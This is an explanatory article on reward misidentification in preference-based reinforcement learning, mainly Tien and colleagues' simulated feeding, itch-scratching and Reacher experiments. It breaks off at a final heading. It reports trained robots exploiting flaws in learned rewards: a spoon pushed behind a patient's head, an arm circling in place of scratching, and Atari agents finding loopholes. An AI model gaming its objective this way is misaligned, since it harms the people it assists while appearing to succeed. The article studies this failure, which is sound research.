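# Reward misidentification in preference-based reinforcement learning on assistive robot tasks

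## What does it mean for a robot to learn the wrong reward from preferences?

Reward misidentification occurs when a robot or other system learns the wrong goal from people's choices between pairs of behaviours. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted a scoring function to such choices in a simulated feeding task, then trained a robot arm to score as highly as it could. The function ranked almost all new pairs of runs correctly, yet the arm learned to carry the spoon towards the patient's face and past it, behind the head. In most of the recorded runs, the spoon had approached from the front, so moving further in one direction also brought it closer to the mouth. The function had learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth.

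### Fitting a reward, then training on it

The arm trains by reinforcement learning, which treats a task as a series of steps. At each step, the world is in some *state* and the robot takes an *action*. In the feeding task, the state includes where the spoon is, how the patient's head is turned, and how much food has reached the mouth, and an action is a small change to the positions of the arm's seven joints. The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A *trajectory* is the record of one run, with all its states and actions in order. A *reward function* gives a number to each state and action, and the sum of those numbers over a trajectory is the trajectory's *return*. A training algorithm runs the current policy, compares the returns of the resulting trajectories, and adjusts the policy to make high returns more likely.

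Preference-based reinforcement learning uses a person's choices to learn the reward function, which an engineer would usually write. The person looks at two trajectories and picks the better one, and each choice becomes a *preference label*. In the first stage, a program fits a reward function, normally a neural network, to the labels. The result is the *learned reward*. In the second stage, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy to maximise the learned reward, and the person need not watch.

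Learning a reward from preferences saves human time. Tien and colleagues trained each policy for a million steps. At ten steps per second, the rate of their feeding simulator, that is about 28 hours of robot time, too long to ask a person to grade every spoon movement. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought the method to large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and needed human feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment. The learned reward scores the rest, including situations the person never judged.

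To fit a reward to choices, one needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $R(\tau)$ for the return of trajectory $\tau$. The probability that a person prefers trajectory $B$ to trajectory $A$ is then

$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{e^{R(B)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(B) - R(A))}}$$

If $B$ has a return of −30 and $A$ a return of −32, the difference is 2, and the person picks $B$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88. The probability would be 0.5 with equal returns and above 0.99 with a difference of 5. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

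Fitting runs the formula backwards. The labels are known and the rewards are not, so the program looks for the network weights $\theta$ that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. If each pair $(i,j)$ in the data means that someone preferred trajectory $j$ to trajectory $i$, the quantity to maximise is the likelihood

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \prod_{(i,j)} \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}}{e^{R_\theta(\tau_i)} + e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}}$$

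A network that gives −30 to the preferred trajectory and −32 to the other contributes a factor of 0.88 for that pair. If the person had chosen the other trajectory, the network would contribute only 0.12, and the next weight update would narrow the gap between the two values or reverse it.

This formula uses only the differences between returns, so adding the same constant to every return changes nothing. A learned return of 45 therefore cannot be compared with a true return of 45, and one can only ask which of two behaviours the same function scores higher. Each label also provides little information. A run in the feeding simulator lasts 200 steps, so one either-or label covers 400 state-action pairs but constrains only two sums, one for each run. The network has to infer how to divide the credit among the steps, and among the dozens of measurements that describe each step, from how the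 labels vary across many pairs of runs, and many different functions can fit all of those labels.

### Why anyone would ask for comparisons

The obvious alternative is to write the reward by hand. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear what that formula is. A robot trained on a simple approximation often scores well on the formula without doing what the person wants. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, add that the designer needs to know a good deal about the task, because the choice of reward affects both what the robot learns and how well it learns.

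A person could instead show the robot what to do. But Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) point out in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that a demonstrator has to be able to perform the task, while a judge only has to recognise a good outcome. A person may be unable to give a good demonstration when controlling a robot with many joints and a nonhuman shape. Asking people for numerical scores avoids the need for demonstrations, but Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

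Each comparison carries little information. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that comparisons yield a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan (2019) calls preference-based learning very inefficient because it tries to recover a continuous function of many variables from yes-or-no answers. Palan proposes using demonstrations, even poor ones, to narrow the search first.

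The alternatives to learning from preferences are especially weak in physical assistance. People who would use a wheelchair-mounted arm often cannot guide it through a movement. According to *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (2021), they are limited to joysticks, devices operated by sipping and puffing air, or brain-computer interfaces, none of which matches the many ways the arm can move. A single hand-written reward is also a poor fit, because the right way to help depends on the person. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) mentions a user with a spinal cord injury who may need the robot to keep a larger distance, to protect the wheelchair, and to approach more slowly in order to feel secure. Users also care about having a say. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) reviews earlier work in which people felt that fully autonomous assistance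 reduced their agency, and in which personalised systems for eating, reaching and handing over objects improved their opinion of the robot.

Comparisons take these users time and effort. Shankar and colleagues asked ten adults with partial or complete paralysis to compare pairs of robot behaviours on video. Full coverage required 153 comparisons, but participants completed about 41 before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. At that pace, one person would need more than nine hours to label the smallest training set in Tien and colleagues' study (780 comparisons) and more than 600 hours to label the largest (52,326). Experiments on this scale use a program to answer instead. *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning* (2024) used scripted users who answered 5,000 queries per task and user type, and Tien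 and colleagues generated all their labels from a formula for scale and reproducibility.

### Assistive Gym

For the feeding and scratching tasks, that formula comes from *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019), an open-source physics simulator of robots that give people physical help. Zackory Erickson also co-wrote the misidentification study. The researchers built the simulator because research on robots that touch people is expensive and risky, while a simulated robot can make mistakes without hurting anyone and go through thousands of trials in a few hours. Other researchers can use it to compare control algorithms or robots, or to build their own assistive tasks. The simulated person can have a tremor, weak joints or a limited range of motion.

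Assistive Gym contains six tasks that adults who need physical assistance commonly ask for. Erickson and colleagues trained four commercial robots on each task, using a hand-written reward. The last column gives the success rate of the robot with the highest reward, over 100 runs in which the person held still.

| Task | What the robot has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Itch scratching | Reach a random spot on the right arm and make small scratching movements there, with less than 10 newtons of force | 54% |
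| Bed bathing | Wipe the right arm of a person lying in bed | 24% |
| Drinking | Tip a cup of small spheres, standing in for water, into the mouth | 72% |
| Feeding | Bring a spoonful of small spheres, standing in for food, to the mouth without spilling | 88% |
| Dressing | Pull the sleeve of a hospital gown up the left arm | 26% |
| Arm manipulation | Lift an arm that hangs off the bed and lay it beside the torso | 8% |

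A robot can therefore learn feeding and scratching, at least part of the time, when it trains on the right reward. A study of wrong rewards needs that baseline. Robots did badly at arm manipulation even with the right reward, so a bad result there with a learned reward would be little evidence about that reward.

Assistive Gym has a component that Erickson and colleagues call human preferences, which is a set of hand-written penalties and doesn't involve comparing trajectories. The robot is penalized for moving the tool fast, pressing hard, spilling food on the person or letting food enter the mouth at speed. The simulator adds these penalties to the reward for completing the task, and the experiments on misidentification use the total as the *true reward*. The researchers use it to decide which of two trajectories is preferred, hide it from the robot during learning, and then use it to grade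 the final policy. Because they know the true reward, they can measure exactly how far a learned reward has led the robot astray. They couldn't do this with a real patient, whose wishes aren't written down as a reward function, but this also means that the experiments don't include any patient's wishes.

The later *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds five tasks of this kind, including feeding and scratching, to run on graphics processors, and simulates them up to 412 times faster than Assistive Gym. Part of the speedup comes from simpler physics, with rigid bodies of basic shapes and no cloth.

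### Early reports

Learned rewards had produced unwanted behaviour well before anyone tried them on simulated patients. Christiano and colleagues normally kept collecting comparisons while the agent trained, so that people also judged its newer behaviour. When they instead used only comparisons from the beginning of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. They attributed this to changes in the agent's behaviour during training, which meant that a reward fitted to early behaviour captured only part of what mattered later.

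A year later, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward functions learned in successful training runs on nine Atari games, froze them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents that had learned the reward and the game together, and in three games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye) they did much worse. They had found loopholes in the learned reward, so the predicted reward rose while the actual score collapsed.

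They also separated the possible causes of a bad result, and the later definition of misidentification builds on much the same distinctions. When a program answers the comparisons according to the true score, the result can be bad because the reward function fits the data poorly or because the agent fails to maximise the learned reward. When people answer, they may also label carelessly or want something other than the score. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the human judge penalised the character's death, which the game's score does not.

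Tien and colleagues describe all this earlier evidence as anecdotal. That seems slightly harsh on Ibarz and colleagues, who ran the frozen-reward comparison on every game they had, although their published curves of rising predicted reward and falling scores show only one training run per game. Both earlier groups came across the failure while trying to make the method succeed, and neither set out to vary the reward function's inputs to see which of them led the agent wrong.

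### When a failure counts as misidentification

A robot trained on a learned reward may behave badly because there were too few labels, the network was too small, or reinforcement learning failed to find a good policy. Tien and colleagues reserve the term *reward misidentification* for cases where the learned reward has low test error, but a policy that maximises it performs poorly under the true reward. Two checks distinguish these cases from the other failures.

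The first concerns how well the learned reward fits the preferences. The researchers form pairs from trajectories held out of the reward network's training and measure its *test accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the learned reward gives the higher return to the trajectory that is truly better. If test accuracy is high and close to the accuracy on the training pairs, the network has not merely memorised its data, and lack of data or capacity is not an obvious cause of a wrong reward. But the unseen pairs come from the same process as the training pairs, so high test accuracy is evidence for the learned reward only on behaviour of that kind.

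The other check tests whether policy training is at fault. It uses the learned reward to score two policies, one trained on the learned reward (the *learned-reward policy*) and one trained on the true reward (the *true-reward policy*). If the learned-reward policy behaves badly but still scores higher, the training algorithm has optimised the learned reward as intended, so the fault must lie in that reward.

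In HalfCheetah, a standard test in which a simulated two-legged runner has to move forward, the second check found misidentification with 780 comparisons but not with 52,326. With 780, the learned reward gave its own policy 1,608 points and the true-reward policy 1,101, while the true reward gave them 1,627 and 3,447. The learned reward was misidentified even though its accuracy on held-out pairs was 97%. With 52,326 comparisons, the runner still did badly, earning 1,237 points under the true reward, but the learned reward gave the true-reward policy 816 points and its own policy only 191. It ranked the two policies correctly, but training had failed to produce a good runner. Tien and colleagues attribute the difference from their other tasks to the simplicity of the HalfCheetah reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, a quantity the network receives directly as an input.

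The check proves a fault when the learned reward scores bad behaviour above good. When the reward scores the good policy higher, it may still contain a loophole that this training run did not reach. Tien and colleagues say that one could reasonably expect better-tuned training to succeed on the large HalfCheetah data set, which is plausible, but they did not demonstrate it.

The definition also distinguishes reward misidentification from two related failures. In reward misspecification as researchers usually study it, a designer writes a wrong reward, whereas here the wrong reward results from fitting data. In goal misgeneralisation, a policy learns to pursue the wrong goal even though the reward during training was right.

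### Causal and distractor features

To explain what a misidentified reward gets wrong, the study starts with the reward network's inputs. At each step, the network receives a list of numbers, or features, that describe the state and the action. The true reward depends only on the *causal features*. The rest are *distractor features*, which may well correlate with the true reward in the recorded data, because both have a common cause or because of how someone collected the runs.

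In the feeding task the list has 40 numbers. The researchers classify 19 as causal, including the difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, the forces on the person, and the amount of food in the mouth, on the floor and on the person. They classify the other 21 as distractors, including the position of the head and the angles of the robot's seven joints. The true reward contains no term for joint angles. But the arm has to bend in certain ways to reach the mouth, so certain angles occur with high reward, and a network trained only on the labels has no direct way to distinguish whether the labels resulted from the angles or from reaching the mouth.

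The boundary between causal variables and distractors is less clear than those names suggest. The list includes the spoon's current position among the distractors, yet the formula for the comfort penalties uses it with the spoon's previous position, presumably to calculate speed. Tien and colleagues note that a variable may be causal in one context and not in another. Scratching has clear examples, since the force on the tool means something different on the itch than away from it.

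A learned reward can also be wrong without relying on a distractor. The definition includes faulty or incomplete relations between causal features and reward that happen to hold throughout the training data. The spoon behind the patient's head is an example. The reward should depend on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the network used the signed difference, so the predicted reward kept rising after the spoon had passed the mouth.

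## What happened in the feeding and itch-scratching experiments?

Tien and colleagues first posted the study with the misplaced spoon in April 2022 and published the final version in 2023 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The study covers three simulated tasks. Two of them, feeding and itch scratching, come from Assistive Gym. In the third, Reacher, an arm with two joints has to bring its fingertip to a target point. For each task, they compared a policy trained on the learned reward with one trained on the true reward.

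The researchers made the reward easy to learn. The labels contained no errors, and wherever a task's usual inputs left out something the true reward depends on, they added it. Labeling errors and missing inputs therefore can't explain the failures.

### The true rewards, term by term

At every step, the simulator computes the true reward for feeding as a sum of four terms:

$$R = W_{\text{distance}}\,r_{\text{distance}} + W_{\text{action}}\,r_{\text{action}} + W_{\text{food}}\,r_{\text{food}} + r_{\text{comfort}}$$

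Each $W$ is a fixed weight. The distance term, $-\lVert x_{\text{mouth}} - x_{\text{spoon}} \rVert$, is the negative of the straight-line distance between the spoon and the mouth. It reaches its maximum of zero when the two meet, and it gives the same value to a spoon ten centimetres behind the mouth as to one ten centimetres in front of it. The action term, $-\lVert a \rVert$, penalizes large joint movements. The food term depends on how much food is in the mouth and how much is on the floor.

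The comfort term adds up the penalties that Erickson and colleagues built into the simulator, with these weights:

| Penalty | Weight | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the tool fast | 0.25 | yes | yes |
| Pressing on the person away from the target | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| Pressing with more than 10 newtons near the target | 0.05 | yes | yes |
| Spilling food on the person | 1.0 | yes | no |
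| Letting food enter the mouth at speed | 1.0 | yes | no |

*PrefCLM* (2024) uses the same feeding task and lists all five among its penalties. *DynaMITE-RL* (2024) uses only the first three in an adapted version of the scratching task. A larger weight doesn't mean a more important penalty, because the weights multiply different quantities, such as speeds, forces and amounts of food.

The scratching reward has the same structure as the feeding reward, with a scratch term in place of the food term. The published formula still includes a spoon and a food term, evidently left over from feeding. The robot earns the scratch term when its tool touches the arm within a set radius of the itch, more than a minimum distance from the previous point of contact, without pressing too hard, so it earns nothing from this term by resting the tool on the itch or scraping the arm elsewhere. Recognising a scratch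 requires the tool's position and force at both the current and the previous step, all of which were among the reward network's 42 inputs.

Reacher has only 13 inputs and a much simpler reward:

$$R = -\lVert x_{\text{fingertip}} - x_{\text{target}} \rVert - \lVert a \rVert^2$$

The arm loses reward for being far from the target and for applying torque at its joints. The reward formula contains no term for how the arm bends or how fast it turns.

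### From an expert robot to 52,326 labels

To obtain trajectories of varying quality, the researchers first trained an expert policy on the true reward, then had the robot ignore it with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and take a random action instead. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. In a feeding run of 200 steps, about 40 steps are random at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and all of them are random at $\varepsilon = 1$.

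Average performance falls as $\varepsilon$ rises, so the collection contains runs ranging from expert to very poor. Tien and colleagues cite earlier work in which a mixture of expert and random actions covered more situations than either alone. They also tried a common alternative, recording a policy at successive stages of its training. On Reacher, the random-action method did about as well or better, so the choice of method does not seem to have caused the failure there.

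The researchers paired every trajectory in a set with every other, so $n$ trajectories gave $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. A program then labelled each pair from the true returns, however small the difference. The small dataset had 40 trajectories and 780 pairs, the medium one 120 and 7,140, and the large one 324 and 52,326. Another 60 trajectories, kept out of the reward network's training, supplied 1,770 test pairs.

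The datasets contain less information than these totals suggest. Every label compares two runs by the same score, without error, so the 52,326 labels in the large dataset contain no more information than a ranking of 324 runs from worst to best. In feeding, those runs total 64,800 steps.

### Training the reward and the policies

The reward network had two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, and turned the measurements and action from one step into one number. The researchers fitted it to the labels using the Bradley-Terry formula, with at most 100 passes through the data. Training stopped sooner if the error on a separate validation set had not fallen for ten passes, a common guard against memorising the training pairs. They tuned settings such as the learning rate only coarsely, on the medium dataset, because of the computation required.

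They then used the learned reward to train a policy for a million steps. For feeding and scratching, they used proximal policy optimization, which limits how far the policy can shift after each batch of steps. Each batch had 19,200 steps, or 96 feeding runs, so training took about 52 batches. For Reacher, they used soft actor-critic, which also gives the policy an incentive to keep its actions varied. The true-reward policies trained for the same number of steps. The researchers trained with three random seeds, the numbers that set a program's random choices, and averaged the results.

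A million steps amount to 5,000 feeding runs, about 15 times as much behaviour as the large dataset contains, and the learned reward had to score all of it.

### Results with the largest dataset

With 52,326 pairs, the learned rewards ranked between 93% and 98% of the test pairs correctly. The policies trained on them did far worse than the policies trained on the true reward:

| Task | Test accuracy | Success, learned-reward policy | Success, true-reward policy | True reward, learned-reward policy | True reward, true-reward policy |
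|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | −27.4 | 128.9 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | −47.2 | 248.4 |
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | −42.7 | −5.6 |

According to *Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020), Assistive Gym counts a feeding run as a success when at least 75% of the food reaches the mouth, and a scratching run as a success when the robot makes at least 25 scratching motions near the itch. The robot trained on the learned reward had a negative true reward, while the other robot earned 248, which suggests that the first robot hardly scratched at all. Missing the success threshold would not be enough to show this, because a robot could scratch usefully and still make fewer than 25 scratches in 20 seconds.

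In feeding, the robot looks better by success rate than by true reward. Most of the food reached the mouth in 60% of runs, yet the average true reward was below zero. If the successful runs had earned as much as the true-reward policy's average, the other 40% would have had to average about −265. Either the failed runs earned very low reward, or the robot also lost a good deal of reward in runs that count as successes.

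The results meet both criteria for misidentification. Accuracy on the training pairs was 98.7% in feeding and 95.4% in both scratching and Reacher, close to the test accuracy in each case. The learned reward also gave the policy trained on it the higher return in every task: 277 against 124 in feeding, 16.6 against 10.3 in scratching, and 45.0 against 3.4 in Reacher.

The scratching returns differ by 6.3. Given two runs with those returns, the network would use the Bradley-Terry formula to predict a probability of about 99.8% that a person would choose the robot that fails to scratch.

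The true-reward policies did much better than Erickson and colleagues' baselines for the same tasks (88% and 54%), even though the baselines had ten times as many training steps. Tien and colleagues don't explain the improvement. Their batch sizes and policy networks differed from Erickson and colleagues', and details of the simulation may have differed too. The gap between learned and true reward doesn't depend on the older baselines, but the very high figures for the true reward are specific to this setup.

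### What the robots did

In the recorded runs, the learned feeding reward correctly gave spilling food a lower score than feeding the patient. But the trained robot pushed the spoon into the patient's head and kept moving it until it was behind the head.

The scratching robot kept its tool near the itch and turned the last section of its arm in circles. The reward network had given too much weight to the movements of the last two of the arm's seven joints. It ranked flailing below scratching when comparing recorded runs, but the robot trained on it still learned another kind of flailing. An observer might mistake the circling for an attempt to scratch because the tool is close to the itch.

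The Reacher arm folded up and spun. Some recorded runs also showed a folded arm, and the learned reward correctly scored such a run below one in which the fingertip reached the target. But the network mistakenly gave joint speed a small positive weight. In the training data, states with high true reward had slightly higher joint speeds. The weight hardly affected the total at ordinary speeds, but a fast enough spin scored higher than reaching the target. The true reward fell because the arm stayed away from the target, and the torque needed to spin may also have been penalized.

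### The effect of more comparisons

Larger datasets improved the learned reward's test accuracy in all three tasks, but only feeding improved much. Each cell gives the test accuracy, followed by the success rate of the policy trained on that reward:

| Task | 780 pairs | 7,140 pairs | 52,326 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 89.1%, success 5.7% | 96.0%, success 43.7% | 97.6%, success 60.3% |
| Itch scratching | 86.9%, success 0.0% | 91.8%, success 0.3% | 92.8%, success 1.3% |
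| Reacher | 93.9%, success 4.0% | 96.2%, success 5.3% | 96.6%, success 10.0% |

The success rate on the feeding task rose by 38 percentage points between 40 and 120 trajectories and by another 17 between 120 and 324. The true reward also rose, from −153 to −45 to −27, but stayed far below the true-reward policy's 129. Successes increased nearly eightfold while test accuracy rose only from 89.1% to 96.0%.

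Scratching did not improve comparably. Its 1.3% success rate would correspond to four successes in 300 runs, and its true reward went from −57 to −68 to −47, with no clear trend.

In Reacher, the additional labels in the large dataset made the learned reward slightly more accurate than it was with the medium dataset. The success rate of the resulting policy doubled from a very low level, but its true reward fell from −11.9 to −42.7.

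The feeding failure also seems easier to repair than the main results suggest. In a separate experiment on missing inputs, Tien and colleagues report that a policy trained on a learned reward with access to all the causal features succeeded in 97.3% of runs and earned a true reward of 126, almost as good as the true-reward policy. In their main results, the success rate was only 60.3%, even though the learned reward also had access to those features.

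A larger reward network probably explains the difference. The researchers' figure for how far this policy strays from the recorded runs matches, to three decimals, their figure for a network with three layers of 256 units. They also report that feeding with the large dataset benefited from bigger networks. The 60.3% result still shows that a robot trained on a reward with 97.6% test accuracy can feed poorly, but not that 324 trajectories are too few to learn feeding. Scratching is better evidence of a persistent failure.

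### HalfCheetah and Lunar Lander

The results were different for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner. The reward learned from 780 pairs scored a poor runner above a better one. The reward learned from 52,326 pairs ranked the runners correctly, and the fault there was in policy training. The reward learned from 7,140 pairs gave almost equal scores to the policy trained on it (684) and the true-reward policy (676). The policy trained on it was the best of the three learned-reward runners, with 2,968 points under the true reward against 3,447 for the true-reward policy.

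As the dataset grew, success rose from 39.7% to 64.7%, then fell to 33.0%, while accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 97.1% to 99.3% to 99.7%. The policy trained on the most accurate reward therefore had the lowest success rate. Better training could improve that policy under both the learned and true rewards, but in scratching, a policy that earned more of the learned reward might only circle more vigorously.

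In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to land gently and upright on a landing pad. With the largest dataset, the learned reward had a test accuracy of 94.3%. The policy trained on the learned reward scored −1.4 under that reward and −747 under the true reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored −6.3 and 179. With both smaller datasets, the policy trained on the learned reward was also bad but still scored higher under the learned reward than the true-reward policy did.

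Lunar Lander is somewhat weaker evidence than the main tasks because its true reward depends on how much a score has changed since the previous step, and the previous score is not among the network's nine inputs. The network has to estimate the change from the spacecraft's speeds and engine use.

### How far the results reach

Tien and colleagues describe their tasks as benchmarks that exhibit the failure. That choice suits their aim of studying what makes the failure better or worse, but it means the results can't show how common the failure is. The HalfCheetah results suggest that its frequency depends a good deal on the task.

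The main results also give only averages over three seeds, which is a small number. A feeding success rate of 60.3% could mean that all three robots succeeded about 60% of the time, or that two succeeded 90% of the time and the third almost never did. The scratching result is less ambiguous, because with an average of 1.3%, none of the three robots could have succeeded in more than about 4% of its runs.

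Even when the reward is right, a robot that does well in this kind of simulator may not assist people well. Erickson and colleagues had eight able-bodied adults, aged 19 to 24, use virtual-reality headsets to receive help from simulated robots trained on the benchmark's own reward. The robots performed poorly. In pilot tests, some of the scratching and bathing robots didn't even move their tools closer to the person.

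The simulated people had fixed heights and waist bends, while the real participants varied in both. When the researchers varied both during training, the new robots scored about the same as the old ones in simulation but did significantly better with the participants. The true-reward policies' 97% and 99% success rates are therefore a benchmark within the simulator, and a real patient might get much worse help from the same policies.

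No other group appears to have published a replication of the feeding or scratching results. *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, a 2022 workshop paper, reports the failure on the same three tasks, but it is an earlier version by the same team. The code repository from Tien and colleagues lists Reacher, HalfCheetah and Lunar Lander but neither assistive task, so it isn't enough on its own to rerun the feeding and scratching experiments.

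Other researchers have used the assistive tasks without settling the question. *Improving Assistive Robotics with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) revisits the benchmark's baseline training for feeding and scratching, using the hand-written reward. *Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning* learns rewards from scripted answers on both tasks, but its robots first train on the task reward. The feeding robot has therefore already practiced bringing a spoon to the mouth when preference learning begins, and the preferences concern only how the person likes the task done. *PrefCLM* also starts with a feeding robot trained on the true reward.

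Other work independently supports the broader claim that learned rewards pick up the wrong cues. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) studies the problem on its own benchmark. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), a simulated robot has to handle the larger of two cubes, and the researchers swap the cubes' colours after the reward is learned. Ordinary learned rewards often mixed up size and colour and failed after the swap. Those researchers built the misleading cue into the task on purpose, whereas the misleading patterns in feeding and scratching came from the way a competent robot moves.

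## Why can a reward model that ranks almost every test pair correctly still train a bad policy?

Tien and colleagues recorded their test runs in the same way as the training runs, so test accuracy is an average over behaviour of that kind. Policy training instead searches for the behaviour with the highest learned reward, which may be unlike anything in the recorded runs. An error that affects only a few unusual runs barely lowers test accuracy, but it can determine which behaviour the policy learns.

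### The spoon on a line

The feeding failure is easy to work through by hand if the spoon moves along a single line, from front to back through the patient's mouth. Let $y$ be the spoon's position in centimetres, with the mouth at zero, negative values in front of the face and positive values behind the mouth. Keep only the distance term of the true reward, so that each step earns $-|y|$. The learned reward uses the signed position instead, so each step earns $y$. Here are three runs of four steps each:

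| Spoon's position at each step | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|
| −20, −15, −10, −5 | −50 | −50 |
| −20, −10, 0, 0 | −30 | −30 |
| −20, 0, 20, 40 | −80 | +40 |

In front of the face, $-|y|$ and $y$ are equal. The first two runs differ by 20 under either reward, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the same probability to a person's choice between them under both rewards. Comparisons between runs that stay in front of the face therefore can't distinguish the two rewards, however many there are. The third run does distinguish them, because the learned reward scores it 70 points above the run that stops at the mouth, while the true reward scores it 50 points below.

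Comparing the second run with the third would be strong evidence against the learned reward, but the data must first include a run like the third. In the training data for feeding, Tien and colleagues found far more low-reward states in front of the mouth than behind it, so the labels contained little evidence that overshooting the mouth is bad. The test pairs had the same gap. If one of the 60 test runs overshot, it would appear in 59 of the 1,770 pairs. A learned reward that ranked that run wrongly against every other run, but made no other mistakes, would still have a test accuracy of 96.7%, compared with the 97.6% that the actual feeding reward scored.

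The labels don't determine what the reward should be behind the head, so the learned reward there depends on how the network extrapolates. This kind of network computes a piecewise linear function. Its slope could have changed at the mouth, but too few labels depended on such a change. Tien and colleagues measured how the learned reward varied with the spoon's position and found a nearly constant upward slope. A correct reward would have started to fall as soon as the spoon passed behind the head. The scratching reward had the same flaw in one coordinate of the tool's position.

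The researchers call these failures causal confusion, a term from imitation learning research for relying on an input that accompanies the right action but is not a reason for it. The term suits Reacher, where the learned reward increased with joint speed, a distractor. It fits feeding only loosely, because the learned reward there uses a causal feature in the wrong form. Even if every input were correctly sorted into causal features and distractors, the network would still have to learn to take the feature's absolute value.

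### How policy training reaches the error

Early in training, the spoon is still in front of the face, and the learned and true rewards both rise as it approaches, so the policy improves under both. The two rewards diverge once the spoon reaches the mouth. The training algorithm varies the robot's actions to explore, so some runs carry the spoon slightly too far. Those runs earn more learned reward than the runs that stop in time, so the algorithm makes their actions more likely. The next batch of runs then starts from a policy that overshoots a little, and the runs that overshoot most again earn the most learned reward.

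Nothing in this loop corrects the drift, because Tien and colleagues collected all the labels before policy training began and nobody judged the policy's new behaviour. The training algorithm keeps each shift in the policy small, but shifts in the same direction add up over about 50 batches.

A learned reward can train a bad policy even if it doesn't overestimate returns on average. Suppose a robot could try a thousand unfamiliar behaviours, each with a true return of −80, and the learned reward's estimates were off by random amounts, as often too low as too high, with a standard deviation of 50. The average estimate would be correct, but training searches for the behaviour with the highest estimate. The highest of a thousand such estimates is typically a little over three standard deviations above the average, at about +80, well above the −30 for feeding the patient properly. With a million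 behaviours, the highest estimate would be around +160.

A real reward model's errors are correlated. A neural network that misjudges one position behind the head will misjudge nearby positions in a similar way, so a robot gets fewer independent chances to find an overestimate than the number of behaviours it could try. But a smooth error is easier to find, because a reward that rises steadily past the mouth leads the policy there one step at a time, while the policy would reach an isolated overestimate only by luck.

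### What comparisons can determine about a reward

Comparisons may not contain enough information to determine a reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly how much comparisons can reveal. A reward is *partially identifiable* when several reward functions fit the data equally well, even if the data are unlimited. Their analysis assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, all of which the learner can fully observe, and that people's choices follow the model the learner uses. It also assumes that the learner sees every possible pair of trajectories compared often enough to know how often each one wins.

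Under those assumptions, the kind of comparison determines what remains unresolved. A *transition* is one step from a state, through an action, to the next state.

| Comparisons | What they leave undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy choices between any stretches of behaviour | The reward for impossible transitions |
| Noisy choices between whole runs | The reward for transitions the robot can never reach, and potential shaping |
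| Error-free choices between whole runs | At least the same, and the overall scale of the reward |

*Potential shaping* gives the robot an advance and later takes it back. Assign a number $\Phi(s)$ to every state, with the same value $k$ for all starting states, and change the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$, a number just below 1, is the factor by which each later reward counts for less. The amount added for entering a state cancels against the amount subtracted for leaving it. Over a whole run only the very first term survives, and every return changes by $-k$. No comparison between whole runs can detect the change, and it does no harm, because the best policy stays the best. Doubling every reward is harmless in the same way, and so is any mistake about a transition that the robot can never make.

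Error-free labels contain less information than noisy ones in this theory. If a person picks trajectory B over trajectory A in 88% of repeated trials, the Bradley-Terry formula puts the gap between their returns at 2. A judge who never errs picks B every time, whether the gap is 2 or 200. The size of the gap can matter when the outcome of an action is uncertain. Suppose three trajectories have returns of 0, 4 and 10. An even gamble between the worst and the best averages 5, which beats the middle one. If the middle return were 6, the gamble would be the wrong choice, yet the ranking of the three would be the same. Skalse and colleagues therefore exclude error-free comparisons from the sources that guarantee a best policy. The main labels in the feeding study were error-free.

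None of this explains the spoon behind the head. Potential shaping and rescaling never reverse the order of two runs from the same start, but the rewards $y$ and $-|y|$ put the second and third runs in the table in opposite orders. With every possible run in the data, the learner could tell these rewards apart, even from error-free labels. The theorems assume the learner has seen everything the robot could do, and Skalse and colleagues leave finite data to future work. For a learner with only 324 recorded runs, almost any reward in the region behind the head fits the labels, much as it would for an impossible transition, but the arm can actually go there. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that comparisons identify differences in reward only within the range of behaviour that people compared.

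### How much the data must cover

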